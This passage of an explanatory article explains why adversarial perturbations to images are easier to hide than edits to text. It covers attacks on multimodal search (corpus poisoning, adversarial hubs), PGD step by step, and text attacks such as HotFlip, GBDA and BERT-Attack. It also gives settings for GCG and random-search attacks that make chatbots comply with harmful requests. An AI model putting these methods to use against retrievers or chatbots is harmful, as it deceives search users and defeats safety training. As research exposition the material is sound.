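# Why imperceptible changes to images are easier to find than imperceptible changes to text, and what this means for search

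## What does an attacker change, and what does "imperceptible" mean?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model go wrong. In the best-known kind, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a neural network had labeled correctly, and the network gives it a different label even though it looks the same to people. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this effect in image classifiers in 2013, and other researchers soon looked for it in models that read text. They found that those models can be fooled too, but a reader can see most of the edits that fool them. This difference matters for search because some search systems now use a single model for both images and text, and an attacker may be able to choose which to alter.

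### How a search system compares a sentence with a picture

A retriever is a model that scores stored items against a query and returns the best matches. Many retrievers do this with an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into a fixed-length vector of numbers called its embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that inputs with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system encodes every stored item, encodes the query when it arrives, and sorts the items by cosine similarity:

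cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product. For example, in a toy system whose embeddings have two numbers each, the encoder might place the query "a dog on a beach" at (0.6, 0.8).

| Stored image | Embedding | Cosine with the query |
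|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Empty beach | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Shoe advertisement | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

The dog has the top score, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so it correctly comes first. But the ranking depends only on these directions. If altering the shoe advertisement moved its embedding to (0.70, 0.71), its score would rise to about 0.99 and it would come first, even if it still looked like a shoe advertisement.

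To compare a typed query with a photograph, a search system needs embeddings of both in the same space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model that creates such a space with one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one true caption and 32,767 wrong ones. A retriever built on a model like this is called a multimodal retriever, and it can use text to find images or images to find text. The approach has since spread to audio and video. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Loher, Twu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that embeds both in the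 same space as text and images, for uses that include search.

The image and text encoders receive very different inputs. One common version of CLIP takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, and reduces it to an embedding of 512 numbers. Each colour value is an integer from 0 to 255, but the steps are so fine that researchers treat the scale as continuous. Changing a value from 120 to 121 leaves the picture almost the same.

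CLIP receives text as a sequence of at most 76 tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. Each token has a number, but the number only identifies it, so token 5,001 is not a slightly stronger version of token 5,000. An attacker can replace, add or remove a token, but cannot adjust one by half a percent.

### What the attacker wants

A perturbation is the difference between an original input x and the attacker's altered version x′. For an image, it is the subtraction δ = x′ − x, which gives one number for each colour value. Attackers' goals vary, so "attacking a retriever" can mean several different things.

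An attacker may want to demote a correct match. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) alters both a photograph and its captions to lower their cosine similarity, and counts a success when the right match no longer ranks first. In the toy system, moving the dog photograph to (0.98, 0.20) would lower its score to 0.75, and the empty beach would rank above it. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has the same aim, since the stream stays up only if the copyright holder's matching system fails to connect it with the original.

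Other attackers want an item to appear where it doesn't belong. A seller might want a product photograph to come up for every query about one kind of car and for no others. Zhang, Suya and colleagues call this a concept-specific attack in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). Planting items in a search index so that chosen queries return them is also called corpus poisoning, especially when the items are text passages.

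The most ambitious attack promotes one item for nearly all queries. Zhang and colleagues call such an item an adversarial hub, meaning that its embedding lies close to very many queries. A spammer would want one, as would a vandal trying to break the search engine.

These jobs differ in difficulty, so a success rate for one is weak evidence about another. To demote a match, the attacker only has to move it far enough for something else to overtake it. A promoted item has to beat every competitor for the chosen queries, and a hub has to do so for unrelated queries.

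### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change in each input value would affect the output. A black-box attacker has neither. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also recognises gray-box cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters.

Zhang and colleagues argue that white-box access is realistic for search because many systems run on public models such as CLIP. A black-box attacker can query the system repeatedly and keep the changes that help, provided it returns embeddings or scores. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries for this. The attacker can also build the perturbation on an available model and hope that it works on the target too, a method known as transfer.

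An attack crafted on one model does not reliably work on another. Li and colleagues used the model ALBEF to craft attacks on captioned photographs. They first tried PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard method that takes repeated small steps within a fixed limit. In a search for captions, the PGD attack succeeded 94% of the time against ALBEF and 11% of the time against a version of CLIP. Their own method, which alters images and captions in turn, succeeded 100% of the time against ALBEF and 81% against CLIP. PGD's low success rate against CLIP is therefore due more to the method than to CLIP's safety.

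### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers on adversarial examples use the word loosely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pulled apart several constraints that an attacker might face, and three of them cover most of what people mean:

- **Indistinguishable:** a person who sees the altered version beside the original can't find a difference.
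- **Non-suspicious:** a person who sees only the altered version notices nothing odd about it.
- **Content-preserving:** the altered version still shows or means the same thing, whether or not anyone can see the tampering.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" to show how different edits break different rules. The table lists three of these edits, along with a synonym swap and four changes to a photograph of a dog on a beach.

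| Change | Indistinguishable? | Non-suspicious? | Content-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo: every colour value moves by at most 8 steps out of 255 | usually | usually | yes |
| Photo: slightly tighter crop, warmer colours | no | yes | yes |
| Photo: a black bar across the sky | no | no | yes |
| Photo: a convincing cat in place of the dog | no | yes | no |
| Line: "liken" for "compare" | no | yes | yes |
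| Line: "compares" for "compare" | no | no | yes |
| Line: "Am I gonna" for "Shall I" | no | no | yes |
| Line: "winter's" for "summer's" | no | yes | no |

Some of these verdicts depend on the reader. Someone who knows the sonnet will notice "winter's" or "liken" at once, while someone who doesn't will miss both. Morris and colleagues point out that the setting matters too, since a sentence that looks fine in a small child's homework may look strange in an academic paper.

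The first column is where images and text part company. Every edit to the line gets a "no", and trying other words wouldn't help, because as Morris and colleagues put it, two different sequences of text are "never entirely indistinguishable". (They mean text that looks different on the page. Characters that look identical, or that don't display at all, are an exception.)

A search attacker often doesn't need to satisfy the first column. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker's changes would have to be indistinguishable from the original, and they couldn't find a compelling one. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with odd cropping. A shopper who sees a doctored advertisement has no original to compare it with, so for promotion the second column is usually the one that matters, along with the attacker's message.

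Even so, passing the first test helps the attacker a lot, because an image that passes it also passes the other two. If nobody can tell the image from an ordinary photograph, it looks ordinary and shows what the photograph showed. The attacker can therefore start from any picture without thinking about its content. Someone editing text has to check whether each change reads oddly or alters the meaning, which takes judgement about language.

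### Why researchers measure pixels, and why counting edits works less well

No program can ask a person about every candidate image, so researchers replace the first test with a norm bound, a limit on the size of the perturbation. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues set it at 8/255 of the full range, and Zhang and colleagues at 16/255. The main alternative to the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ2 norm, the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the two can rank changes differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, so it is the larger change under ℓ∞ but much the smaller one under ℓ2.

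The ℓ∞ bound limits how much each pixel value can change, so no part of the image can differ greatly from the original. A computer can also check the limit instantly and enforce it by clipping. Gilmer and colleagues criticize how much weight researchers put on norms, but they accept that a small enough perturbation leaves an image indistinguishable from the original. It takes experiments with people to find out whether 8/255 is small enough, and the result depends partly on how long they look and whether they are trying to find a difference.

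A norm bound excludes many changes that people barely notice, because those changes are very large by any norm. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of sliding a whole image sideways by one pixel. If the image consists of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the slide turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, but the viewer still sees stripes. An attacker can tolerate these exclusions because the region of safe changes within the bound is large enough to be useful.

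For text, the nearest equivalent is edit distance. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, list several versions, of which the best known is Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It is as easy to compute as a norm. Applied to single characters in the Shakespeare line, it gives these results:

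| Edit | Character edits | Effect on a reader new to the line |
|---|---|---|
| "compare" → "compares" | 1 | a visible grammatical mistake |
| "summer's" → "winter's" | 4 | a different meaning |
| "compare" → "liken" | 7 | same meaning, nothing odd |

This order is backwards, because the edit a reader would mind least changes the most characters. A limit of four characters would allow the mistake and the wrong season but rule out the synonym. Counting words instead doesn't help, since all three edits replace exactly one word. Deleting a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas changing one pixel can't turn a cat into another animal. Lowering the limit always makes changes to images harder to see, but it soon stops being possible with text, because the smallest edit is one character and a reader can see it.

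Text attackers typically try to keep the meaning of a sentence and accept that the change is visible, as Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) observe in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*. But a significant share of the edits that their designers assumed would preserve the correct answer either change it or leave human judges disagreeing about what it is.

This makes side-by-side comparisons harder to interpret than they look. Li and colleagues let an attacker change each colour value in the image by up to 8/255 and replace one word in the caption, which is a common pairing in this research. The image budget is meant to produce the kind of change in the first column of the table of changes, and the caption budget the kind in the third. When an image attack succeeds more often than a text attack under such budgets, the gap may come partly from the model and partly from the choice of budgets,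 and we can't separate the two using success rates alone.

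## Why does a tiny change to every pixel move an image's embedding so far?

Moving one colour value by 8 steps out of 255 barely changes an image's embedding. But an attacker can move all 150,528 values at once and choose whether each goes up or down. If every change pushes the embedding the same way, the small effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a simple model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs.

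### Adding up small pushes

Suppose that a retriever scores an image against one fixed query like this:

s(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. With a budget of ε per value, the i-th term can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets that much by raising the value where its weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative:

δ = ε · sign(w), which changes the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

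Every term is then at its maximum, so no other perturbation within the budget moves the score further. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of values n even though no value changes by more than ε.

For example, suppose each weight is either 0.00004 or −0.00004. Changing one colour value from 0 to full brightness would change the score by only 0.00004. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255, each in whichever direction raises the score, would raise it by about 0.19. In the toy search for "a dog on a beach", the empty beach scored 0.16 below the dog, so that increase would put it first.

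Now suppose the attacker picks each sign by tossing a coin. Most of the pushes cancel out. The average change in the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is εm√n, or about 0.0005. The ratio between the aligned and the random perturbation is therefore

εmn / εm√n = √n = √150,528 ≈ 388

Both perturbations change every value by exactly the same amount and have the same length. Only the pattern of signs differs.

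The figure of 388 is a maximum because it assumes that all the weights are the same size. It falls to about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve around zero, and to 39 if only 1% of the values affect the score. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports the same kind of gap for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, which withstood at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. The gap widened as the number of inputs grew. Theories that link a trained network's vulnerability to its number of inputs are more contested.

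Because random noise so rarely lines up with the weights, training on it also does little to protect a model from an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount at every pixel. Adversarial images still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

### From a weighted sum to a neural network

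A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but very close to any particular image it behaves roughly like one. The gradient supplies the weights, one for each colour value. Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in place of w and called the result the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x))

Here L is the loss, the quantity the attacker wants to raise, and ∇L(x) is its gradient with respect to the colour values. The attack takes a single step. For a simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, the formula gives the exact worst case, and the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the full range, which is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. On a photograph, changing the colour values by about one level out of 255 made GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, give a different label.

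Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their attack, FGSM, has held up better than that explanation. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the explanation on piecewise linear networks, which divide the space of possible images into regions and compute an exact weighted sum within each one. They traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found every region it crossed. If the explanation were right, the line should have stayed in one region, or the weights should have barely changed along it. Instead, the line crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient at the original image was off by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were also more linear than ordinary ones, which counts against the idea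 that linearity is the flaw.

Retrieval adds a simpler limit. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the score can't keep rising in proportion to ε.

The weighted sum is therefore a poor guide to how far an embedding will move, but the contrast between aligned and random changes holds up better. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi (2016) derived bounds showing that a nonlinear classifier can resist random noise well while remaining vulnerable to worst-case changes, as long as the boundary between its classes doesn't curve too sharply. The gradient changes as the image changes, so an attacker can take a shorter step and then measure the gradient again.

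### Projected gradient descent, step by step

That is the idea behind PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test of image classifiers. Their loss measured how badly the classifier got the label wrong. A retriever has no labels, so the attacker uses the embedding instead. To promote an image for a query with embedding q, the loss can simply be their cosine similarity, where f is the image encoder:

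L(x′) = cos(f(x′), q)

An attacker can demote an image by lowering its similarity to the right caption or by pushing its embedding away from where it started. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, took the second approach, measuring the change with KL divergence. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, combined both. They needed access only to an image encoder, and their altered images misled several chatbots built on that encoder.

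Whatever the loss, the procedure is the same:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget. An attacker who wants to push the embedding away from its starting point needs the random start, because at the original image the distance is zero and the gradient is zero too, so it gives no direction.
2. Run the image through the encoder and compute the loss.
3. Run the calculation backwards (backpropagation) to get the gradient for every colour value.
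4. Move every value up or down by a fixed step α, according to the sign of its gradient.
5. Pull any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range.
6. Repeat until the image reaches the desired rank or the planned number of steps runs out.

In symbols, with colour values from 0 to 255:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) )

The symbol Π stands for step 5. It clips value i to the range from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(255, xᵢ + ε), where xᵢ is the original value. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point out that this clipping is a true projection, meaning that it returns the nearest image that satisfies both limits. (The method is called "descent" because optimizers conventionally minimize, and raising L is the same as lowering −L.)

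An image with only two pixel values is small enough to work through by hand. Let the values be 100 and 3, with a budget of 8 and a step of 4. Write a and b for the changes to the two values, and suppose that the angle between the image's embedding and the query's, in degrees, is

angle = 60 − 3a + 2b − 0.6ab

The attacker wants a smaller angle, since that means a higher cosine. Raising the first value by one changes the angle by −3 − 0.6b, and raising the second by one changes it by 2 − 0.6a. At the start these slopes are −3 and +2, so the attacker should raise the first value and lower the second.

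| | First value | Second value | Cosine with the query | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 3 | 0.50 | up, down |
| After update 1 | 104 | 0 (clipped from −1) | 0.65 | up, up |
| After update 2 | 108 | 4 | 0.84 | up, up |
| After update 3 | 108 (clipped from 112) | 8 | 0.93 | up, up |
| After update 4 | 108 (clipped from 112) | 11 (clipped from 12) | 0.97 | at the limit |

After the first update, the slope for the second value is 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.4. Its sign has flipped, so PGD now raises the second value instead of lowering it. FGSM would have used the whole budget in one step based on the first slopes, giving 108 and 0, with a cosine of only 0.71.

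### What continuity contributes

Colour values vary almost continuously, so the score has a slope with respect to each one, and backpropagation computes all the slopes together. An attacker without it could nudge each value separately and measure the score, but one round would take 150,528 extra runs of the encoder, one per value. With backpropagation, the attacker needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as a few runs.

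A gradient describes only an image's immediate surroundings, so it is most useful to someone who can take small steps. Mądry and colleagues found that perturbations align less with the original gradient as they grow. PGD handles this by recalculating the gradient after each step. A step can also help without reaching the goal. In the two-pixel example, a cosine of 0.65 might not reach first place, but it is a better starting point than 0.50. Someone replacing words can't try part of a swap in this way.

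The attack could still fail if it kept getting stuck in poor local maxima, but it rarely seems to. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same images from 100,000 random starting points each. The loss rose fairly steadily and soon levelled off, and the final values for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations were very different from one another, so an attacker could reach roughly the same loss in many ways and didn't need a lucky starting point.

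Often an attack doesn't need most of its steps. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The network with ordinary training mostly failed after the first step, and after all 20 it got none of 10,000 test images right. This was an easy target, with images of 28 by 28 pixels and a limit on how much each pixel could change that was about three times as large as 8/255. The networks Durgule trained on adversarial images resisted the attack for much longer.

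### How attackers use it now

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each colour value separately, so changing one value doesn't reduce how much any other can change. It therefore makes sense to use only the sign of the gradient, even though a slope of 0.5 and a slope of 0.001 then produce the same step. If the steps were proportional to the slopes, colour values with small slopes would change by much less than the budget allows.

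The drawback of sign steps appears near the top of a hill, where the slopes get gentler but the steps stay the same size, so the attack can keep jumping back and forth over the peak. Tao, Long and colleagues note that sign steps aren't guaranteed to settle on the best answer, even in simple problems with a single peak.

Attackers use sign-based methods anyway. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) call them the "de facto standard" and observe that even elaborate recent attacks on image-and-text models use PGD internally. Their retrieval tests used a budget of 8/255, with ten updates of 2/255 each. Zhang, Yi and Sang used a budget of only 2/255 over ten updates. When they altered only the photographs, the best version of their attack on the model ALBEF succeeded about 60% of the time in searches for the matching captions.

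More updates can make an attack less likely to work on a model other than the one it was built on. Tao, Dai and colleagues built attacks on one image classifier, ResNet-50, and tried them on another, Inception-v3. The success rate was 37.1% after two updates and only 15.5% after twenty. They blame the constant step size and propose shrinking the steps as the attack goes on. This change improved the strongest existing retrieval attack they tested, which alters captions as well as images, from 54% to 60% when it was built on ALBEF and used against a version of CLIP.

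I doubt that overshooting explains the whole decline, because the basic sign method succeeded 99.7% of the time against ResNet-50 itself. Longer runs may also fit the images to quirks of ResNet-50 that Inception-v3 doesn't share.

### Why rounding seldom stops the attack

PGD can produce fractional colour values, and saving the image in a common format rounds each one to a whole number, which changes it by at most 0.5.

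If the rounding errors are unrelated to the gradient, they behave like the coin-toss perturbation and mostly cancel. In the weighted-sum model with equal weights, an aligned change of 8 steps moves the score about 10,000 times as far as typical rounding errors do. An attacker can also avoid rounding by starting PGD from the original image with a whole-number step size and budget, so that every value it produces is a whole number.

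Rounding can seriously weaken attacks that look for the smallest change that works. If such an attack moves a value by 0.3 of a step, saving the file rounds the value back. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced C&W, a well-known attack of this kind, notes that rounding rarely affects FGSM with a budget of a tenth of the range but can't be ignored for the much smaller changes that C&W makes.

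Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, measured the difference on three classifiers of small photographs. After pixel values were rounded to the nearest whole number, PGD still succeeded about 98% to 99.6% of the time, while C&W succeeded 24% to 74% of the time. This comparison favors PGD because its budget was 0.3 of the full pixel range, much larger than 8/255. Some other sign-based attacks with the same budget dropped to around 85%.

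Other tools lose far more. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source attack programs and found that 14 became less successful once the pixel values were converted to whole numbers, in some cases falling from 100% to about 10%. A success rate measured before the image is saved can therefore be far too high. Of the 14, only FGSM could be set to avoid the loss entirely.

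An attacker who has the gradient can usually undo the damage from rounding. Zhu and colleagues rounded each value up where the gradient was positive and down where it was negative, so that rounding became one more small step of the attack. This change alone brought both PGD and C&W back above 99% on all three classifiers. The attacker can therefore search without restricting values to whole numbers and round them at the end.

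## How do attackers search for damaging text edits?

Rounding to the nearest valid input rarely ruins an attack on an image, because it moves each colour value by at most half a level. It does far more damage in text, where it can move the input much further than the attacker's last gradient step did.

### Why a gradient step lands on no word

A text encoder first looks up each token in a table to get a vector of numbers. This token vector, often called a word embedding, is separate from the embedding that the encoder later computes for the whole text. Token vectors consist of numbers, so backpropagation finds a gradient for each of them, as it does for colour values, but only the vectors in the table correspond to tokens.

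Suppose a seller wants the listing "Sturdy shoes for the city" to score higher for the query "a dog on a beach" by changing only the last word. In this toy example, each word has a vector of two numbers.

| Last word | Token vector | Score of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| city | (2, 2) | 0.50 |
| town | (3, 1) | 0.52 |
| park | (3, 4) | 0.58 |
| coast | (5, 4) | 0.60 |
| desert | (8, 3) | 0.46 |

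The scores follow a formula. If a vector lies a units to the right of "city" and b units above it, the listing scores

0.50 + 0.05a + 0.02b − 0.01a²

At "city" the gradient is (0.05, 0.02), so a PGD step of 0.5 moves the vector to (2.5, 2.5). The score there would be 0.53, but no word has that vector. The nearest word is still "city", so rounding cancels the step, and an attacker who rounded after every step would never leave "city".

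Rounding once at the end works better. Ten steps lead to (4.5, 7), where the score would be 0.66. The nearest word is "coast", which scores 0.60, so more than a third of the gain disappears. Real token vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and in that case the nearest word may not improve the score at all.

Trying every edit isn't practical either. With CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are 983,020 ways to replace one token in a 20-token text and about 459 billion ways to replace two. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Attackers therefore use several methods that look for good edits, which may not be the best ones.

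### Ranking words and trying substitutes

The simplest approach needs only the model's scores. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used it against text classifiers built on BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. They also used the original BERT to suggest the substitutes:

1. Hide one word at a time behind a mask token and record how far the score of the correct label falls. A large fall marks an important word.
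2. Sort the words by importance and keep only a set percentage from the top of the list.
3. Run the whole sentence through BERT once and take its K most likely words at every position. The sentence stays unmasked, because a model that sees only "I like the" and a gap is as likely to suggest "dog" as "cat".
4. Remove very common words such as "the" and, when the classifier judges sentiment, antonyms.
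5. Try each substitute for the most important word. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the most damaging substitute and go on to the next word.

An attacker can run the same procedure against a retriever by replacing the label's score with cosine similarity, and researchers have since used it to alter captions in attacks on image-and-text models. The procedure requires one evaluation for the original text, one for each word, and one for each substitute, so a 20-word listing with ten substitutes for each of three words requires 51 evaluations.

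On restaurant and shop reviews averaging 157 words, BERT-Attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% with an average of 273 evaluations per review. TextFooler, an earlier method that also ranks words, needed 743, and a genetic algorithm needed 6,137 and reduced accuracy less. These are old results on old classifiers, but they give an idea of how many evaluations a search takes.

The ranking can miss important words when they have similar meanings. If a listing contains both "dog" and "puppy", hiding either one may barely change the score because the other conveys much the same thing. Both then rank low, although replacing them together might change the score a lot.

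### Estimating every swap at once

An attacker with gradients can estimate the effect of a swap without running the model on it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for single characters and then for words. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to a token vector, then

estimated change = (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old is the vector of the current token and e_new is the vector of its replacement. One forward and one backward pass give g at every position. Multiplying g by the table of token vectors gives an estimate for each of the 983,020 possible single-token replacements in the 20-token text.

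In the toy listing, g is (0.05, 0.02). Replacing "city" with "coast" moves the vector by (3, 2), so the estimate is 3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.19. The estimates for the other words are calculated the same way.

| Replacement for "city" | Move | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| desert | (6, 1) | +0.32 | −0.04 |
| coast | (3, 2) | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| park | (1, 2) | +0.09 | +0.08 |
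| town | (1, −1) | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The estimate ranks "desert" first, although it is the only word that lowers the score. The estimates for "park" and "town" are close because those words are near "city". The score levels off and then falls on the way to "desert", which the gradient at "city" can't show. PGD avoids this problem in images by taking a short step and measuring the gradient again, but a token swap can't be divided into short steps.

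Lei and colleagues give the same explanation for the weak results of attacks that rely on the estimate, adding that even synonyms can have token vectors that are far apart. They compared three methods on a fake-news classifier, each allowed to replace 20% of the words. Choosing synonyms by the estimate alone succeeded 12.8% of the time, while testing replacements on the real model, one word at a time, succeeded 28.4% of the time. Their method used the size of the gradient to choose up to five words, then tested combinations of substitutes on the real model. This succeeded 45.4% of the time and took about a fifth as long as the one-word method. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the classifier had built-in randomness that could hide the effect of changing a single word.

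Later attacks use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, describe its usual settings. The attacker appends 20 arbitrary tokens to the request and repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Compute the gradient at each of the 20 positions.
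2. For each position, list the 256 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Create 512 candidate texts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the lists.
4. Run the model on all 512 and continue from the best.

In the toy listing, a shortlist of two words would contain "desert" and "coast". Two forward passes would show that "desert" hurts and "coast" helps.

### Turning the choice of word into a probability

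*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) replaces the discrete choice of each word with a continuous one. Its attack, GBDA, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, and the model receives the average of the token vectors weighted by those probabilities. The attacker can therefore move half a percent of the probability from one word to another and follow the gradient, as with an image.

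But the averages don't correspond to words, and they can mislead. In the toy listing, "city" scores 0.50 and "desert" scores 0.46. An equal mixture of the two has the vector (5, 2.5) and scores 0.57, higher than either word, but it can't appear in a listing.

GBDA limits this problem by adding random noise to the mixtures and sharpening them, so that one or a few tokens dominate each one:

1. Give each token at each position an adjustable number θ, with a high value for the original token and 0 for the rest.
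2. Add random noise to these numbers, divide by a temperature T, and convert the results to probabilities with a softmax. A lower temperature brings each mixture closer to a single token. This procedure is called the Gumbel-softmax.
3. Compute the loss for ten such mixtures and use the gradient to update θ.
4. After 100 updates, draw up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities, and stop at the first one that fools the model.

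Before the noise and the temperature, a softmax gives token j this probability:

p_j = exp(θ_j) / (exp(θ_1) + exp(θ_2) + … + exp(θ_V))

The starting value of θ determines how closely the mixture resembles the original text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) sets it to 20 for the original token in a vocabulary of 30,522, which gives that token a probability of 0.99994. The mixture has to match the text this closely because the paper measures how embeddings respond to tiny changes. Guo and colleagues wanted to move away from the original, so they used 12 or 15, which would give the original token a probability of about 0.84 or 0.99 with the same vocabulary.

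Their attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%, while BERT-Attack left a comparable one at 10.6%. The final probabilities were also useful against other models. An attacker could optimize them on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and then draw texts from them until one fooled a BERT classifier. Against the news classifier, this took 107 attempts on average and required only its predicted labels.

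Saving the result can change the model's input in text too. A list of tokens might contain "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer may split the saved word into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely spoiled an attack.

A more serious limitation is that GBDA can replace tokens but can't easily insert or delete them. *SPARTA* (2025), which uses GBDA as a baseline, notes this. Its own attack looks for paraphrases in the latent space of a text autoencoder, a model that compresses sentences into vectors and turns vectors back into sentences.

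*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) brought the method closer to PGD. It gives each position a probability of being edited, as well as a probability for each substitute. At every step, it draws 20 real texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients, updates the probabilities and projects them back within the limits. The loss is computed on real texts, so mixtures like the one of "city" and "desert" can't inflate it.

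With five steps, TextGrad beat the best competing attack that used only the model's outputs on all five tasks that Hou and colleagues tried. They also ran a greedy search with the same list of substitutes, which shows how much the search method contributes. Against BERT, TextGrad's success rate was 2.5 to 14 percentage points higher than greedy search's, depending on the task. The gradient therefore helps even when both attackers choose from the same words, but greedy search already achieves most of TextGrad's success rate.

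### Searching at random

An attacker can also use random search, which needs no gradients or estimates. It changes some tokens, runs the model, and keeps the change if the score improves. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues developed a version for attacking chatbots that replaces a block of up to four neighboring tokens and uses smaller blocks as the search goes on. Ben-Tov and Sharif configured it to test 128 candidates at each step and to start again with new tokens after 50 steps without progress.

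Most random changes are useless, but the attacker finds the helpful ones by testing them on the real model instead of relying on estimates that could be wrong. The method also works for black-box attackers, including customers of a company that sells embeddings through an online interface.

### What the search costs

The table compares these methods by how many times they run the target model. The figures for HotFlip and random search depend on an assumed search length, and the others are based on published settings or results.

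| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on an image, 10 updates | 10 | 10 |
| HotFlip, 5 swaps, following the 10 best partial edits | about 50 | about 50 |
| TextGrad, 5 steps of 20 samples | 100 | 100 |
| BERT-Attack on a 43-word news item | 213 on average | 0 |
| GBDA | 1,000 to 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Random search, 500 steps | 64,000 | 0 |
| GCG, 500 steps | 256,000 | 500 |

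These runs have different goals, so the table doesn't rank the attacks by efficiency. GCG writes 20 tokens of its own to force a particular answer from a chatbot, which is much harder than changing a classifier's label. The counts also exclude calls to the language models that some attacks use to check fluency.

HotFlip uses the gradient, as PGD does, and needs only a few times as many passes through the model. The large pass counts come from testing candidate edits on the model itself, which attackers do because gradient estimates are unreliable over jumps as large as a text edit.

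In practice the attacker can test many candidates at once, and short texts are quick to process. Guo and colleagues needed about 20 seconds for each altered text. Ben-Tov and Sharif needed about an hour on one graphics processor for a 500-step GCG run against a chatbot with 12 billion parameters. Both times are manageable for an attacker who needs only a few successful texts.

### When greedy search is guaranteed to work well

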